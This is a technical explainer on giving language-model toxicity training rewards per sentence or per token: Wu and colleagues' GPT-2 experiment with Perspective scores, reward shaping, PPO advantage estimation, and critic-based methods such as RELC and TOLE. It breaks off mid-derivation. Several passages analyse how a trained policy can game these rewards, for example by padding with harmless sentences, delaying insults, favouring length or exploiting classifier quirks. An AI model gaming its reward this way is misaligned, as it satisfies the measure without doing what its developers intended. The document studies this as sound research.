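There is probably enough marked data to train a reward model. Wu and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 2,800 marked answers, and the competition data contain three times as many marked comments. All of these comments had been rated toxic, so a reward model would also need examples of clean text, which Schouten and colleagues got by adding non-toxic comments from the same source. The mismatch between online comments and a language model's outputs is harder to fix, though it affects Perspective too.

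For sentence-level rewards, however, human-marked spans may not be worth the effort. Once a highlight is rounded to the whole sentence, it shows only that the sentence is toxic, which Perspective, trained on millions of rated comments, can already estimate. The highlights add only which words in the sentence are toxic, and small differences over those words can sharply lower agreement.

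## How is a span-level toxicity objective defined and optimised?

PPO needs a reward for every token, even if most of those rewards are close to zero. Wu and colleagues calculate the reward for token t as

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

where:

- k numbers the reward models, of which the question-answering experiment has three.
- j numbers the segments of the output. Each reward model can have its own way of cutting the text.
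- Tⱼᵏ is the position of the last token in segment j for reward model k. The expression 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) equals 1 at that token and 0 at all others.
- Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives segment j of output y, written in response to prompt x.
- wₖ is the weight of reward model k.
- The last term is the KL penalty from the first section, with strength β.

One token can end several segments. The final full stop of an answer, for example, ends a sub-sentence, a sentence and the whole answer. Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. If the last sub-sentence is relevant (+1), the last sentence contains an error (−1) and the answer scores 0.2 for completeness, the full stop's reward before the KL penalty is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.06 = −0.14. A comma earlier in the same sentence ends only a sub-sentence, so its reward before the penalty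 is 0.3 or −0.3. A token in the middle of a sub-sentence receives only the KL penalty.

With one reward model, a weight of 1 and one segment covering the whole output, the formula reduces to the whole-output reward.

### The toxicity reward

For toxicity, Perspective is the only reward model, and it scores the text as it grows. Let Pⱼ be Perspective's score for the first j sentences together, and P₀ the score for the empty text before the first one. The last token of sentence j then earns

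Pⱼ₋₁ − Pⱼ

which is the score before the sentence minus the score after it. A sentence that makes the text more toxic has a negative reward.

Here is the bus example with invented scores:

| Sentence added | Perspective score so far | Reward | Token that earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | |
| The bus was late again. | 0.05 | −0.05 | 6 |
| The driver is an idiot. | 0.70 | −0.65 | 12 |
| We got home by nine. | 0.60 | +0.10 | 18 |

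The first sentence is penalised 0.05 although it is harmless, because a classifier rarely gives a text a score of exactly zero. The third sentence receives a reward of 0.10 because it dilutes the insult. This extra detail requires one call to Perspective per sentence instead of one per output.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The rewards for an output with n sentences add up to

(P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + … + (Pₙ₋₁ − Pₙ) = P₀ − Pₙ

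Each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This is a telescoping sum. In the bus example, −0.05 − 0.65 + 0.10 = −0.60.

The whole-output reward for the same text is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, which is 1 more than the sum of the sentence rewards. The gap is 1 − P₀ for any output, however long or toxic. Adding the same constant to every output's total doesn't change which policy has the highest expected total, so both rewards have the same best policy. If the sentence rewards help, it is because they let training get closer to that policy in the time available.

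This would not be true if Perspective scored each sentence separately, because the scores wouldn't cancel and the total would depend on how many sentences the output had.

The two rewards also need the same KL penalty, which they didn't have in the experiment. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both and chose the pair that gave similar perplexity. This led to a β of 0.3 for the whole-output reward and 0.1 for the sentence-level reward. The effect on the best policy can be large. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

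π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a text that scores 0.6 for toxicity and one that scores 0. Under the best policy for β = 0.3, the toxic text is e⁻² or 0.14 times as likely as the clean one. For β = 0.1, it is e⁻⁶ or 0.0025 times as likely. So the sentence-level run had a less toxic target, apart from any advantage in learning.

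### Reward shaping

The cancelling scores are an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the general form. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each token of delay. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. Whatever Φ is, every action keeps the same advantage, so the best policy doesn't change either.

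For the toxicity reward, the potential is 1 minus the Perspective score of the sentences completed so far, or the whole-output reward that the text would earn if it stopped there. After the output ends, the potential is zero. In the bus example, it starts at 1, then falls to 0.95 after the first sentence, 0.30 after the second and 0 at the end. The original reward is 0.40 at token 18 and zero elsewhere. With γ = 1, shaping gives:

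- token 6: 0 + 0.95 − 1 = −0.05
- token 12: 0 + 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65
- token 18: 0.40 + 0 − 0.30 = +0.10

These are the score-change rewards.

Shaping can help even though, by the theorem, it leaves the true advantages unchanged, because PPO has to estimate those advantages with a value model. Schulman and colleagues show that shaping lowers the true value of each state by its potential. With the whole-output reward, the value model has to learn both how toxic the text already is and how toxic it is likely to become. With the score-change reward, Perspective has already scored the existing text, so the value model only needs to predict how that score will change.

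A value model that outputs zero everywhere on shaped rewards gives the same advantages as one that outputs Φ on the original rewards. The score-change reward therefore works like starting the value model at Φ, and it would not help if the value model were already perfect.

Cao and colleagues' method doesn't have this guarantee, because it adds rewards for marked spans to the whole-output reward and these additions don't cancel. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead learns the shaping function and combines it with an ordinary reward model.

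### What changes with discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, the score-change rewards no longer cancel exactly, so the return depends on when an insult appears. If γ is 0.99 and an insult receives a penalty of 0.65 wherever it appears, the penalty discounted to the first token is 0.62 when the insult ends at token 6 and 0.55 when it ends at token 18. The policy can therefore increase its return by placing insults later, even if the final toxicity score is the same.

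Discounting also distorts the whole-output reward by encouraging the policy to stop early. A clean text that earns 0.95 is worth 0.90 after discounting if it ends at token 6, but 0.80 if it ends at token 18.

Shaping can still preserve the best policy for a discounted reward, but the formula must include γ, and Wu and colleagues' formula does not. With γ included, even a token in the middle of a sentence would have a small reward. If the potential is 0.95 and γ is 0.99, that reward is 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.95, or about −0.01.

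Their paper lists γ among PPO's settings but doesn't give its value for the toxicity experiment. The public code doesn't show which value was used either. According to its instructions, the Allen Institute for AI's repository, *Fine-Grained RLHF*, has training scripts only for question answering, and the toxicity scripts will follow "soon".

A discount factor of 1 seems most likely, because it is the default in Hugging Face's PPO software and later work with a similar reward also uses it.

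The missing scripts leave two smaller uncertainties. One is the score for the empty text, which does not affect the best policy when γ is 1. The other is whether the program sent Perspective the prompt along with the output. The paper's formula contains only the output. If the program also sent the prompt, the rewards would still telescope, but they would add up to the change in toxicity of the prompt and output together, so the goal would differ from that of a whole-output reward that scores the output alone.

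### Does the same total reward train a better model?

The most direct evidence comes from *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same subtraction to every token. Each token's reward is an ordinary reward model's score after that token minus its score before it. Unlike Perspective, the reward model also takes the prompt as input, so the starting score differs between prompts. But the starting score is the same for every output to a given prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change the best policy.

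RED also requires little computation. The reward model already computes an internal representation at every token when it scores a text, so one pass produces all the rewards.

In question answering with LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, PPO reached an average reward of 1.46 with the score at the end and 3.48 with the RED rewards. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's in 33.5% of cases with ordinary PPO and 59.5% with RED. The RED model also moved further from the starting model early in training. This is consistent with the rewards making learning faster, but it also means that the gain came with a larger KL penalty.

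Li and colleagues also varied the mix of RED and the whole-output reward. The average reward rose as the RED share went from 0 to 1. Because every mixture has the same best policy, this rise is hard to explain except by how well PPO learned from each one.

It seems to matter which tokens receive the reward, but the allocation needn't be exact. Another method splits the final score between tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token. It did worse than ordinary PPO, with an average reward of −0.43. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the RED rewards and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged, RED still did better than ordinary PPO. Random errors tend to cancel over many outputs, while attention weights may repeatedly credit the wrong kind of token.

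The results on harmful text are more mixed. Li and colleagues trained models to be helpful and harmless at once, with a separate reward model for each goal. In four comparisons that used PPO, RED raised the share of outputs scored as safe:

| Starting model and way of combining the two goals | Safe outputs without RED | Safe outputs with RED |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fixed weights | 50.3% | 54.9% |
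| LLaMA, adjustable weight on harm | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA 3, fixed weights | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| LLaMA 3, adjustable weight on harm | 51.6% | 57.3% |

With RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares several outputs to the same prompt and has no value model, the safe share fell from 44.2% to 37.0%. The model became more helpful, but the combined score (helpfulness minus harm) still fell from 0.47 to 0.22. So two rewards with the same best policy can still produce very different models after limited training, including worse ones.

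### PPO with sentence-level rewards, step by step

The toxicity experiment uses standard PPO, and only the calculation of rewards differs from the whole-output version. One round of training works like this:

1. **Sample.** Draw a batch of prompts and let the current policy write outputs. Record the probability of each chosen token. This version of the policy is called π_old.
2. **Score.** Split each output into sentences, get a Perspective score after each one, and put the score changes on the last tokens of the sentences. Then subtract the KL penalty at every token. Some other methods spread a segment's reward over its tokens instead.
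3. **Estimate values.** Run the value model on the text before each token. After the second sentence of the bus example, the reward still to come is +0.10. With the whole-output reward, it would be 0.40.
4. **Calculate advantages.** First find how far each step departed from the value model's expectations:

   δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

   Then add up this surprise and the later ones, giving less weight to those further away:

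   Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

   Schulman and colleagues call this generalised advantage estimation. The decay factor λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the surprise at the token itself counts, as in the simple formula from the section on why to locate toxicity.
5. **Update the policy.** Let ρₜ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under π_old. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

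   min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

   where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.
6. **Update the value model.** Reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed. In Wu and colleagues' version, an older copy of the value model supplies the estimate for the end of the text.

The program usually repeats steps 5 and 6 a few times on the same batch before it samples a new one.

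Suppose the policy gave "idiot" a probability of 0.10 when it wrote the word, and the word's advantage is negative. With a clipping parameter of ε = 0.2, Hugging Face's default, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 0.08, so any further reduction has to come from later batches. For a token with a positive advantage and the same starting probability, the objective stops improving once the probability rises to 0.12.

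Clipping compares the policy with π_old, which changes with every batch, whereas the KL penalty always compares it with π₀. Because the KL penalty is part of the reward, PPO encourages or discourages tokens according to the penalty they received, without differentiating the penalty itself.

For both kinds of reward, Wu and colleagues average the objective over the tokens of each output, then over outputs. A token in a 36-token output therefore has half as much influence on the update as a token with the same advantage in an 18-token output.

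### How far back does the blame reach?

Even with sentence-level rewards, PPO credits each token with all later rewards, so the −0.65 at token 12 also counts against tokens 1 to 6.

The table shows the advantages in the bus example if the value model outputs zero everywhere, γ is 1 and there is no KL penalty. The last column uses the whole-output reward of 0.40.

| Token | Sentence-level, λ = 1 | Sentence-level, λ = 0.95 | Whole-output, λ = 0.99 |
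|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "The" | −0.60 | −0.37 | 0.34 |
| 6, full stop | −0.60 | −0.47 | 0.35 |
| 11, "idiot" | −0.55 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
| 12, full stop | −0.55 | −0.58 | 0.38 |
| 13, "We" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 18, full stop | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With sentence-level rewards and λ = 1, the harmless first sentence has a slightly lower advantage than the insult, because its advantage includes both its own −0.05 and all later rewards. The third sentence is not penalised for the insult. With the whole-output reward, every advantage is positive, including that of "idiot". PPO would make the word more likely in this output, and larger rewards for cleaner outputs would have to outweigh the mistake.

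With an accurate value model, undeserved blame and credit cancel out over many outputs. Suppose that 11 outputs begin with "The bus was late again.", and the final toxicity score is 0.60 in 3 of them and 0.05 in the other 8. The average is 0.20. With P₀ = 0 and λ = 1, the value model gives the first sentence an advantage of −0.40 in each of the 3 toxic outputs and +0.15 in each of the other 8, which sum to 3 × (−0.40) + 8 × 0.15 = 0.

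Lowering λ reduces noise by shrinking the undeserved credit and penalties in each output, but it can also remove a penalty that a sentence should receive. A temporal-difference error 15 tokens later keeps 86% of its weight at λ = 0.99 and 46% at λ = 0.95. If the text begins "Let me tell you about the driver.", that opening may be partly responsible for an insult 15 tokens later. A good value model lowers its estimate as soon as the opening is complete, so the opening receives its share of the penalty immediately. If the estimate doesn't drop then, λ = 0.95 discards more than half of that share.

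Schulman and colleagues explain that a λ below 1 biases the result only if the value model is inaccurate, while a γ below 1 does so even if the value model is perfect. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, a λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. They found the bias too large with λ = 0.

Wu and colleagues chose λ = 0.99 for the whole-output reward and 0.95 for the sentence-level reward after a search. Output length may explain the difference. In an output at the 48-token limit, the first token receives 62% of the weight of a reward on the last token at λ = 0.99, but only 9% at λ = 0.95. A whole-output reward has to reach much further back than a sentence-level reward, so it needs the higher λ, at least until the value model is good enough to detect toxicity earlier in the text.

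### Do these rewards favour short or long outputs?

A span-level reward can change how much the model writes, because a longer output contains more spans. The effect depends on how the rewards add up. Besides using the score change as the reward, one simple option is to subtract 1 for each toxic sentence. Another is to give +1 for each clean sentence and −1 for each toxic one.

The table compares their totals for three outputs, assuming that the empty text scores 0, a clean text of any length scores 0.05, and a text with one toxic sentence scores 0.60.

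| Reward | 3 clean sentences | 10 clean sentences | 9 clean sentences and 1 toxic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score change | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| −1 per toxic sentence | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 per clean sentence, −1 per toxic sentence | +3 | +10 | +8 |

**Score change.** Only the final score counts, so length matters only if it affects that score. Under the best policy, two outputs with the same final score keep the relative likelihood they had in the original model, even if one is much longer. Padding can still raise the reward, as in the bus example, where the policy gained 0.10 by adding a harmless sentence after the insult. The reward also does little to discourage further insults once a text is very toxic. If the score is already 0.95, they can lower the reward by at most 0.05 in total.

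When the reward is −1 for each toxic sentence and 0 for each clean one, another sentence can lower the total but never raise it, so the safest output is an empty one. If each sentence has a 10% chance of being toxic, the expected total is −0.3 for three sentences and −1 for ten. The pressure to be brief weakens as the model gets better at writing clean sentences.

Schulman and colleagues faced the same problem in their robot experiments. The robots lost reward for effort and hard impacts, and an attempt ended when the robot fell, so the best policy might otherwise have been to fall quickly. The researchers added a small constant reward at every time step to encourage longer attempts, 0.2 for the two-legged robot and 0.05 for the four-legged one.

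If each clean sentence earns +1 and each toxic sentence earns −1, the policy can gain more from adding sentences than from avoiding toxicity. When each sentence has a 10% chance of being toxic, it earns 0.8 on average, so ten sentences earn 8 and three earn 2.4. Nine clean sentences and one insult also earn 8, while three clean sentences earn only 3. If the number of tokens is limited, the policy can earn more by writing many short sentences.

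Even a small weight on each sentence can strongly favour longer outputs. If each clean sentence adds 0.1 to the reward instead of 1, and β is also 0.1, then under the best policy a clean output with seven extra sentences is about 1,100 times as likely as a shorter clean output that the original model was equally likely to write.

In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, which used rewards of this kind, raising the weight of the relevance reward from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers 32% shorter on average, and removing that reward made them 76% longer. At the middle weight of 0.3, the reward model classified only about 51% of sub-sentences as free of faults, so an average sub-sentence earned almost nothing. Background information was more likely to count as irrelevant, and the policy could raise its reward by leaving it out. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea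 that such rewards favour long outputs.

For factual errors, about 82% of sentences passed, so an average sentence earned 0.63 before weighting. Removing this reward made answers 23% shorter, perhaps because it had encouraged extra sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the model began to answer directly without drawing on the reference passages. Both explanations may be true, and the third reward, for completeness, also favoured longer answers.

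Toxicity is more like the factual errors in this respect, since most sentences are clean even before training. A reward of plus or minus one per sentence would therefore probably push a model towards longer outputs, unless the length limit or a correction to the rewards prevented it. Yin and colleagues report that their segment-level rewards improved ordinary RLHF without "length hacking", so the problem is avoidable even when the rewards don't telescope.

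## What happened when GPT-2 was trained with sentence-level toxicity rewards?

GPT-2 became less toxic and stayed more fluent when trained with sentence-level rewards than with a single reward for the whole output. Wu and colleagues presented this result at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. GPT-2 was four years old by then, so the experiment is useful for comparing the two rewards but not for showing the lowest toxicity a language model can reach.

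### How the experiment worked

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with PPO on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Unlike InstructGPT, the model was not first fine-tuned on example answers. Some runs used the whole-output reward (1 minus the Perspective score), and the others used the change in score after each sentence.

Each run had 200,000 episodes. In each episode, GPT-2 wrote one output of at most 48 tokens (roughly 36 words), which was then scored. GPT-2 sampled each token from only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Training took about 22 hours on two A100 GPUs, and all reported scores are averages over three runs.

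The researchers searched the same grid of settings for both rewards:

| Setting | Values tried | Whole-output reward | Sentence-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight β | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Decay factor λ | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Number of sampled outputs | 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 4 |

That makes 81 combinations per reward, from which they picked settings that gave the two models similar perplexity. They then tested the saved version of each model that had the lowest toxicity on a separate set of validation prompts.

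### The results

In the test, each model generated four outputs per prompt, and Perspective scored all four. The toxicity figure is the highest of the four scores, averaged over prompts. The other columns are averages over the same outputs. Perplexity is computed with a larger GPT-2 model, and diversity is roughly the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
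|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.931 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.922 |
| PPO, whole-output reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.926 |
| PPO, sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.932 |

The sentence-level reward cut toxicity by 58% and raised perplexity by 2%, compared with 32% and 23% for the whole-output reward. The diversity scores give no sign that either model reduced toxicity by repeating a few bland phrases.

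GeDi and DExperts, which steer GPT-2's word choices during generation, made the text much less fluent. Lu, Welleck and colleagues had already published a stronger method in *Quark* (2022), which used a reward to fine-tune a language model to be less toxic. Wu and colleagues cite *Quark* but leave it out of their results. In a later table by Cao and colleagues, Quark has an average maximum toxicity of 0.196, compared with 0.218 for ordinary PPO and 0.314 for DExperts.

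The score of 0.081 is the average toxicity score of each prompt's worst output, so it doesn't mean that 8.1% of the outputs were toxic. The average could have fallen from 0.130 to 0.081 because every prompt's worst output became slightly milder, or because the worst output went from 0.8 to 0.1 for 7 prompts out of 100 and stayed the same for the rest. The second change would matter much more to users, but the average doesn't show which one happened.

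The numbers also look low next to those in other papers. The table by Cao and colleagues gives untrained GPT-2 a toxicity of 0.527, not 0.192, probably mainly because they take the worst of 25 outputs. This is the usual practice, and *RealToxicityPrompts* and *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) follow it too. In the table by Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 writes at least one toxic output in 25 tries for 52% of prompts. If every output had the same independent chance of being toxic, that chance would be about 3%, and four tries would produce a toxic output for only 11% of prompts. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true figure would be higher, but still well below 52%. The length limits differ too (20 tokens against 48), so 0.081 shouldn't be compared with a figure from the 25-output test.

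### How fast did the models learn?

With sentence-level rewards, toxicity on held-out prompts fell much faster during training, and perplexity stayed low. Wu and colleagues conclude that these rewards are more sample-efficient, meaning the model needs fewer outputs to reach a given toxicity. They suggest this is because the reward shows where the toxic content is.

The sentence-level reward can require more classifier calls even if it needs fewer training outputs. Forty-eight tokens probably hold two or three sentences, so 200,000 episodes would need 400,000 to 600,000 calls to Perspective, against 200,000 for the whole-output reward. With three sentences per output, the sentence-level reward saves calls only if the model reaches the same toxicity in under a third as many outputs. The plots count training steps, so they don't show the extra calls, although Wu and colleagues do list them as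 a major limitation.

### Was it the reward or the settings?

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the whole-output runs used three times the KL weight (β) of the sentence-level runs. Wu and colleagues found that a higher β lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so part of the toxicity gap may come from β. The difference in β may also contribute to the faster fall in toxicity in the sentence-level runs, since a lighter penalty lets the model move away from the original GPT-2 sooner.

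However, β alone can't easily explain why the sentence-level model had both lower toxicity and lower perplexity. Lowering β to 0.1 for the whole-output reward should reduce toxicity but raise perplexity above 11.75, which was already higher than the sentence-level model's 9.77. Matching 9.77 would probably take a β above 0.3, outside the range the researchers searched, and that should make the text more toxic. The sentence-level reward therefore probably offers a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency, but how much of the 0.049 gap in toxicity would remain at equal β is unknown.

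The same paper's question-answering experiment supports this reading. The sentence-level runs had a heavier KL penalty than the runs they were compared with (0.3 versus 0.2), but human judges still found fewer errors of every type in the sentence-level runs' answers. This is only indirect evidence about toxicity, because the two sets of runs were also trained on different kinds of human feedback.

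The difference in λ is less of a concern. The researchers also included 0.95 in their search for the whole-output reward but chose 0.99, which suits a reward that arrives only at the end. Being able to use a lower λ, which reduces noise, is arguably one of the benefits of sentence-level rewards.

The two rewards are also centred differently, which the paper doesn't discuss. A clean output earns a total of about 0.9 with the whole-output reward but slightly less than 0 with the score-change reward. This constant gap doesn't affect the best policy, but the value model has to learn it. Until it does, nearly every token in the whole-output runs looks better than expected, including those in insults. The score-change reward could therefore lead to faster learning partly because it is centred near zero, rather than because it shows which sentence was toxic.

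Standard software often corrects for this centring problem. The question-answering scripts in the allenai repository take a mean and a standard deviation for their whole-output rewards, presumably to rescale them. If the toxicity runs did the same, the problem would mostly disappear. But dividing by a standard deviation would also change the size of the penalty set by β relative to the reward, so the whole-output runs might not have had the heavier penalty after all.

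These details matter more because the outputs are short. Each prompt is the first half of a sentence, so the first "sentence" of an output is only the rest of that sentence. If the output contains nothing else, the two rewards differ by a constant and carry the same information. If it contains two or three sentences, the sentence-level reward adds only one or two numbers. It would be a little surprising if these extra numbers alone cut toxicity by a further 38%, though they would be more useful if the value model were weak.

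Training with the whole-output reward with β at 0.1, and separately with the whole-output reward minus a constant, would resolve most of this. At 22 hours per run, three runs of each would take about 130 hours on the same two GPUs. The grid search should already have covered the runs with β at 0.1, but the paper gives results only for the chosen settings.

The paper's human evaluation covers only question answering, so nobody checked the toxicity results by hand. Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score. The experiment therefore shows that sentence-level rewards are better at lowering Perspective's score, but not whether readers would find the text less toxic.

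### Has anyone repeated it?

The toxicity comparison appears to have no published replication. Wu and colleagues released their code in July 2023 without the toxicity scripts, so anyone repeating the experiment has to rebuild it from the paper.

Cao and colleagues came closest in 2024. They trained GPT-2 large on the same task, using a second language model to mark the toxic spans, and report a toxicity of 0.050 and a perplexity of 9.53 under the four-output test. For sentence-level rewards, they list 0.081 and 9.77. These two figures and the diversity score beside them are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so they were almost certainly copied from it. The comparison therefore mixes results from two research groups and two sets of settings.

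In a check that the 2023 experiment lacks, they gave rewards to a similar share of tokens but placed them at random, and the model learned no better than with ordinary PPO. This suggests that extra rewards help only if they are in roughly the right place, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of their own result.

Other researchers have mostly reused the question-answering half of the project. *ALaRM* (2024) uses its data, starting model and three reward models to study how to combine a whole-output reward with more specific ones. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) use the same data and reward models to balance several goals. These papers show that other researchers can use the released materials successfully, but they don't test whether sentence-level rewards reduce toxicity.

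Two papers from 2026 again use PPO on RealToxicityPrompts, though they study the influence of training data and not where to put the reward. *RL-IF* (2026) trains the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write 30-token continuations. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) measures toxicity on 500 held-out prompts at every PPO step. Both use one hate-speech classifier for the reward and a different one for the evaluation, so a model can't get a good result just by exploiting quirks of its reward model. A new version of the 2023 experiment should also use separate classifiers, but perhaps not the same evaluator, because both papers score English text with a classifier from DaNLP, a project for Danish.

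A new version of the experiment would need a different scorer because Perspective is shutting down. Even without the shutdown, it would be unlikely to match the 2023 numbers exactly, since Perspective's scores can change over time. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* addresses this by also scoring its models with an open-weight classifier, which anyone can download and keep. The relative results were the same with both scorers, so a comparison between two rewards may well hold under a different classifier even if the absolute scores change.

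## Can a model locate the toxic spans instead of a person?

A language model or a classifier can locate toxic text well enough to improve training, at least when GPT-2 or Llama 2 generates a few dozen tokens. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 reward words or single tokens without human highlighting. RELC uses a second language model to list the toxic spans, TOLE measures how each token changes a classifier's score, and Text2Grad turns written criticism into marked spans.

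### How RELC works

Cao and colleagues call their method RELC, short for "Rewards from Language model Critique", and call the second language model the critic. The critic's parameters stay frozen. When the policy was GPT-2 large, they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the critic.

The critic receives a definition of toxic language, an instruction to mark the shortest possible span, three worked examples and the text to mark. It outputs a list of quoted spans or "None identified".

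One worked example claims that women are not cut out for physics. The sentence contains no offensive word, but the sample answer marks "even bother with" and "just not cut out for it." as toxic. A critic that follows this example can mark implied stereotypes, which human annotators often disagree on. Another example reports that a cab driver drove away yelling a threat, and the sample answer marks "yelling" and "kill you!". This example may teach the critic to penalise any text that quotes a threat, even a neutral report.

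The reward for token t, before the KL penalty, is

rₜ = w₁ · 1(t = T) · (1 − P) + w₂ · mₜ

where P is Perspective's score for the whole output, and mₜ is −1 if token t is in a toxic span and 0 if it isn't. (The paper gives the value −1 for unwanted spans in its sentiment experiment, and presumably used it for toxicity too.) The main text sets w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0.5, although the appendix lists 0.2 for w₂.

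In the bus example, the whole-output reward of 0.40 still goes to token 18. If the critic marks "idiot", token 11 also gets −0.5.

### Results with GPT-2 and Llama 2

Cao and colleagues trained on the toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and tested on 10,000 non-toxic ones, with 25 continuations per prompt. They also ran a self-critique version, in which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was both policy and critic.

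| Policy | Training | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | PPO, whole-output reward | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| GPT-2 large | RELC | 0.133 | 0.7% | 11.72 |
| Llama 2 | PPO, whole-output reward | 0.276 | 12.53% | not given |
| Llama 2 | RELC | 0.176 | 3.68% | not given |

For GPT-2, RELC cut average maximum toxicity by 39% compared with PPO and made the text more fluent. But the PPO figures come from the *Quark* paper, so differences in settings may explain part of the gap. The Llama 2 comparison is more reliable because *Quark* is older than Llama 2, so Cao and colleagues must have trained that baseline themselves. The reduction there was nearly as large, at 36%. RELC's lead over sentence-level rewards on the four-output test (0.050 against 0.081) also relies on a figure taken from another paper.

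The self-critique result is perhaps the most surprising, because Llama 2 was bad at avoiding toxic text on request, but the spans it marked as toxic were good enough to train a much less toxic version of itself. When Cao and colleagues simply instructed it to continue prompts without toxic content, its average maximum toxicity was 0.409 with one example in the instructions and 0.426 with three.

### Does the gain come from locating the toxicity?

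Cao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 only on the toxic spans marked by the critic, GPT-3.5, without any reward from Perspective. This model's text still scored as less toxic on Perspective than text from the model trained on Perspective's whole-output score. GPT-3.5's marks must therefore agree fairly well with Perspective, and the extra detail in the marks seems to have mattered more than training on the scorer used in the test.

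The other evidence is that randomly placed rewards did no better than ordinary PPO. However, the number of random rewards followed a running average over outputs, so a toxic output probably received about as many as a clean one. The random rewards therefore carried no information about where the toxicity was, and little about how toxic the output was overall. RELC might have worked partly because the critic provided a second measure of the whole output's toxicity. One could test this by adding up the critic's penalties and placing the total on the last token, but the paper doesn't report this test.

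The marks also seem to help only when the critic and the final reward favour the same qualities. In a summarisation experiment, Cao and colleagues used ROUGE-1 as the final reward, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. The critic's marks did not significantly speed up learning as measured by ROUGE-1, but they did help when the final reward came from a model of human preferences.

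Running a critic takes extra computation because it processes a long prompt for every output. In the Llama 2 experiment, RELC still produced less toxic text than PPO for the same number of arithmetic operations. That count excludes the delay from calling a critic through an API, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. They also warn that the critic can't be too small, and that a frozen critic may become less able to evaluate the policy's outputs as the policy improves.

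### How the critic's marks change the goal

Unlike the score-change rewards, the critic's penalties don't telescope, so they can change which policy is best.

One reason is that longer spans get larger penalties. With w₂ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for marking "idiot", 1 for "an idiot" and 2 for "driver is an idiot", although the insult is the same. In the worked example about women and physics, the two marked spans contain ten tokens in total (if each word and the full stop is one token), so the penalty is 5. A one-token slur would get a tenth of that. The instruction to mark the shortest span reduces this problem but can't remove it, because some insults need more words than others.

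The critic's mistakes also become part of the training objective. Suppose a text quotes a two-token insult to reject it. Perspective gives the text a toxicity score of 0.2, but the critic marks both tokens, so the total reward is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. A second text has a toxicity score of 0.6 and no marked tokens, so its reward is 0.4. RELC therefore rewards the second text more, even though the first has the higher whole-output reward.

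The lower toxicity with RELC may therefore come partly from a heavier penalty for toxic words, rather than entirely from faster learning. This doesn't necessarily make RELC worse, because Perspective also makes mistakes and a good critic could correct some of them.

### TOLE and the change in a classifier's score

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, get token-level rewards from an ordinary toxicity classifier. Their method, TOLE, starts from Bayes' rule. Let c mean "the text is not toxic". If one could keep only the non-toxic outputs of the original model, the next token in those outputs would have the probability

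P(yₜ | y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎, c) = P(yₜ | y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) · P(c | y₍₁…ₜ₎) / P(c | y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

The first factor on the right is the token's probability in the original model. The fraction is the probability that the text is non-toxic with the token added, divided by the same probability without it. Suppose the probability of being non-toxic is 0.9 for "The driver is an" and 0.3 once "idiot" is added. The fraction is then one third, so "idiot" should be a third as likely as in the original model.

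A token can therefore appear in a very clean text without deserving any credit, because the text may have been just as clean before it. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward should depend on the change. They use the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, and pass it through the logistic function σ:

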